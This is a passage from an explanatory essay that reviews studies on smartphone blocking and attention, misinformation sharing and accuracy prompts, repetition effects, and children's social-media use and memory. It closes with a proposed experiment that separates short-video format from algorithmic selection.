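The researchers measured attention with a five-minute test in which people press a key when they see a picture of a city and hold back when they see a mountain. Nine in ten pictures show cities, so it is easy to drift into pressing every time.

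| | Blocked group, before → after | Waiting group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use per day | 314 → 161 minutes | 336 → 322 minutes |
| Sustained attention score | 2.75 → 2.91 | 2.85 → 2.81 |
| Mental health, out of 7 | 4.58 → 5.22 | 4.45 → 4.49 |
| Wellbeing, out of 7 | 4.65 → 5.05 | 4.45 → 4.54 |

Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement in attention to reversing about ten years of ageing. The effect was still small by the usual standards, because attention declines slowly with age. The blocked group also started 0.10 below the waiting group and finished 0.10 above it, so some of the gain may be an unusually low starting score returning to normal. But the waiting group also improved when its turn came, from 2.81 to 3.00, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

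The analysis rightly included people who never turned on the block, since those who persevered were probably the most determined. But it left out the third of participants who didn't complete all the surveys, and they had worse attention and mental health to begin with. At the outset, 83% of all participants said they were motivated to use their phones less. Wishful thinking is less likely to improve scores on an attention test than on a mood questionnaire, though someone who expects to concentrate better may try harder.

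The block removed news, games, email and maps as well as feeds, so the trial is weak evidence about recommender systems. It is reasonable evidence that constant internet access makes it slightly harder to concentrate. People slept more and spent more time outdoors and with others, which statistically explained part of the improvement in their mood but none of the improvement in attention. Attention improved within two weeks, which is evidence against permanent damage, at least in adults.

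### Three meanings of critical thinking

Claims of harm to critical thinking are harder to test because the term can mean analytic reasoning, the ability to tell true news from false, or people's own ratings of their reasoning. Self-ratings are the weakest measure because people who reason badly may not notice.

The best-known test of analytic reasoning is the cognitive reflection test. One of its questions, quoted in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. If the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much is the ball? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The question also tests arithmetic, but Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, showed that questions without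 mathematics can measure the habit of stopping to think.

Nguyen and colleagues found no association between short videos and reasoning ability, though few studies had looked for one. There is much more research on false news, and it suggests that people often fail to use the reasoning ability they have.

In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with more than 1,700 American adults, using true and false headlines about the pandemic formatted as Facebook posts. In the first experiment, some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, while others said whether they would share it. Those deciding what to share distinguished far less between true and false headlines. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, a review of such experiments, reports that whether a headline suits someone's politics is a much better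 predictor of sharing than whether it is true, but that truth matters more than politics when people judge accuracy.

Pennycook and colleagues think people don't consider accuracy when they decide what to share. If so, a reminder should help. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pools experiments in which some participants first got a prompt to think about accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants without the prompt were only 0.053 more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The prompt widened this gap to 0.091. That is a 72% increase, but the percentage is large because the initial gap was very small. Willingness to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth, from roughly 0.34 to 0.31.

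Part of the original difference may also come from the wording of the questions. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024) points out that researchers had asked people to judge accuracy "to the best of your knowledge" but left this phrase out when asking about sharing. When the sharing question used similar wording, people distinguished better between true and false claims. So inattention probably isn't the only explanation, and some people may share a doubtful headline because they find it funny or want to annoy certain people.

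None of these experiments used a real feed, but they show a weakness in systems that rank posts partly by the predicted chance of a repost. These systems are trained on decisions in which people pay little attention to truth. They would probably rank different posts highly if they were trained on the same people's judgements of accuracy.

### Repetition, and what children remember

Repetition can also make a false claim more believable. In experiments published in 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that people who had seen a false headline once were more likely to rate it as accurate later, even after a week and even if the headline clashed with their politics. The effect disappeared for absurd claims, such as "The Earth is a perfect square." A feed that filters out posts a user has already seen can still show the same claim in another post.

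Posters and television can also repeat falsehoods, so the case against ranking depends on whether a ranked feed repeats more of them than another feed would. Meta's 2020 election trials provided little evidence that it does. The chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, and leaving Facebook didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

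The main evidence on children comes from cohort studies. *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* (2026) followed 7,528 American children from about age 10 for two years. Those whose social media use was low but increasing did slightly worse on a word-learning test than those who used little or none. They scored 1.4 points lower on the initial trials and recalled 0.4 fewer words after a distracting second list. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported that children in the same cohort who used more social media had lower reading and vocabulary scores.

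The memory study adjusted for earlier test scores, family income, symptoms of depression and attention problems, and other screen use, which is more than most studies in this field do. But it measured social media use over the same two years in which the scores diverged, so falling behind at school may have led children to use social media more. The difference could also be explained by children reading less, whether they spent the time on a ranked feed or messaging friends.

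The effect of chatbots on critical thinking is a separate question from the effect of feeds. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported doing less critical thinking when they used it. But scrolling through a feed doesn't involve handing over a task, as a student does when asking a chatbot to write an essay, so evidence that one reduces effort doesn't show that the other does too.

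The claim that feeds weaken critical thinking is therefore the least supported of the three. There is good evidence that people neglect accuracy when they share things, but little evidence that social media has made them worse at reasoning.

### Separating the format from the algorithm

Short videos and algorithmic selection usually come together. Wirz, Nguyen and Möri (2026), in *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, point out that an algorithm picks each new clip on TikTok, whereas the next episode of a series is fixed once someone has started it. In their survey of 415 people, long sessions of short videos were associated with lower wellbeing and more negative self-evaluations than long sessions of series. But they note that people may feel guilty about using TikTok because they have heard it is bad for them.

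Zhai and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because an app recommended the short videos while participants chose the long ones. If the short-video group remembered less, the cause could be the length of the videos, the constant switching or the algorithm's choices. In Chiossi and colleagues' study, people who scrolled through their own Twitter feeds had no trouble remembering, which is slight evidence that a personal feed alone isn't enough to impair memory.

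A better experiment would pair up participants and vary the format and the selection separately.

| | Videos the system picks for this viewer | Videos it picked for the viewer's partner |
|---|---|---|
| Short clips | Ordinary short-video feed | The partner's clips in the same order |
| Long videos | Personalised queue | The partner's queue in the same order |

People in the two columns would see the same videos, and only the fit between the videos and the viewer would differ. Comparing the columns would show the effect of personal selection, and comparing the rows the effect of the format. Researchers would have to fix the viewing time for some pairs and leave it free for others, because personalised feeds may do harm mainly by keeping people watching.

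To test for lasting decline, the experiment would need to run for months and measure attention, reasoning and body image at least a day after people last watched anything. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take about 3,200 people, more than fifty times as many as Chiossi and colleagues had. Researchers couldn't ethically show more diet videos to girls at risk of an eating disorder, but they could turn off personalized recommendations for some existing users and see whether they improve.
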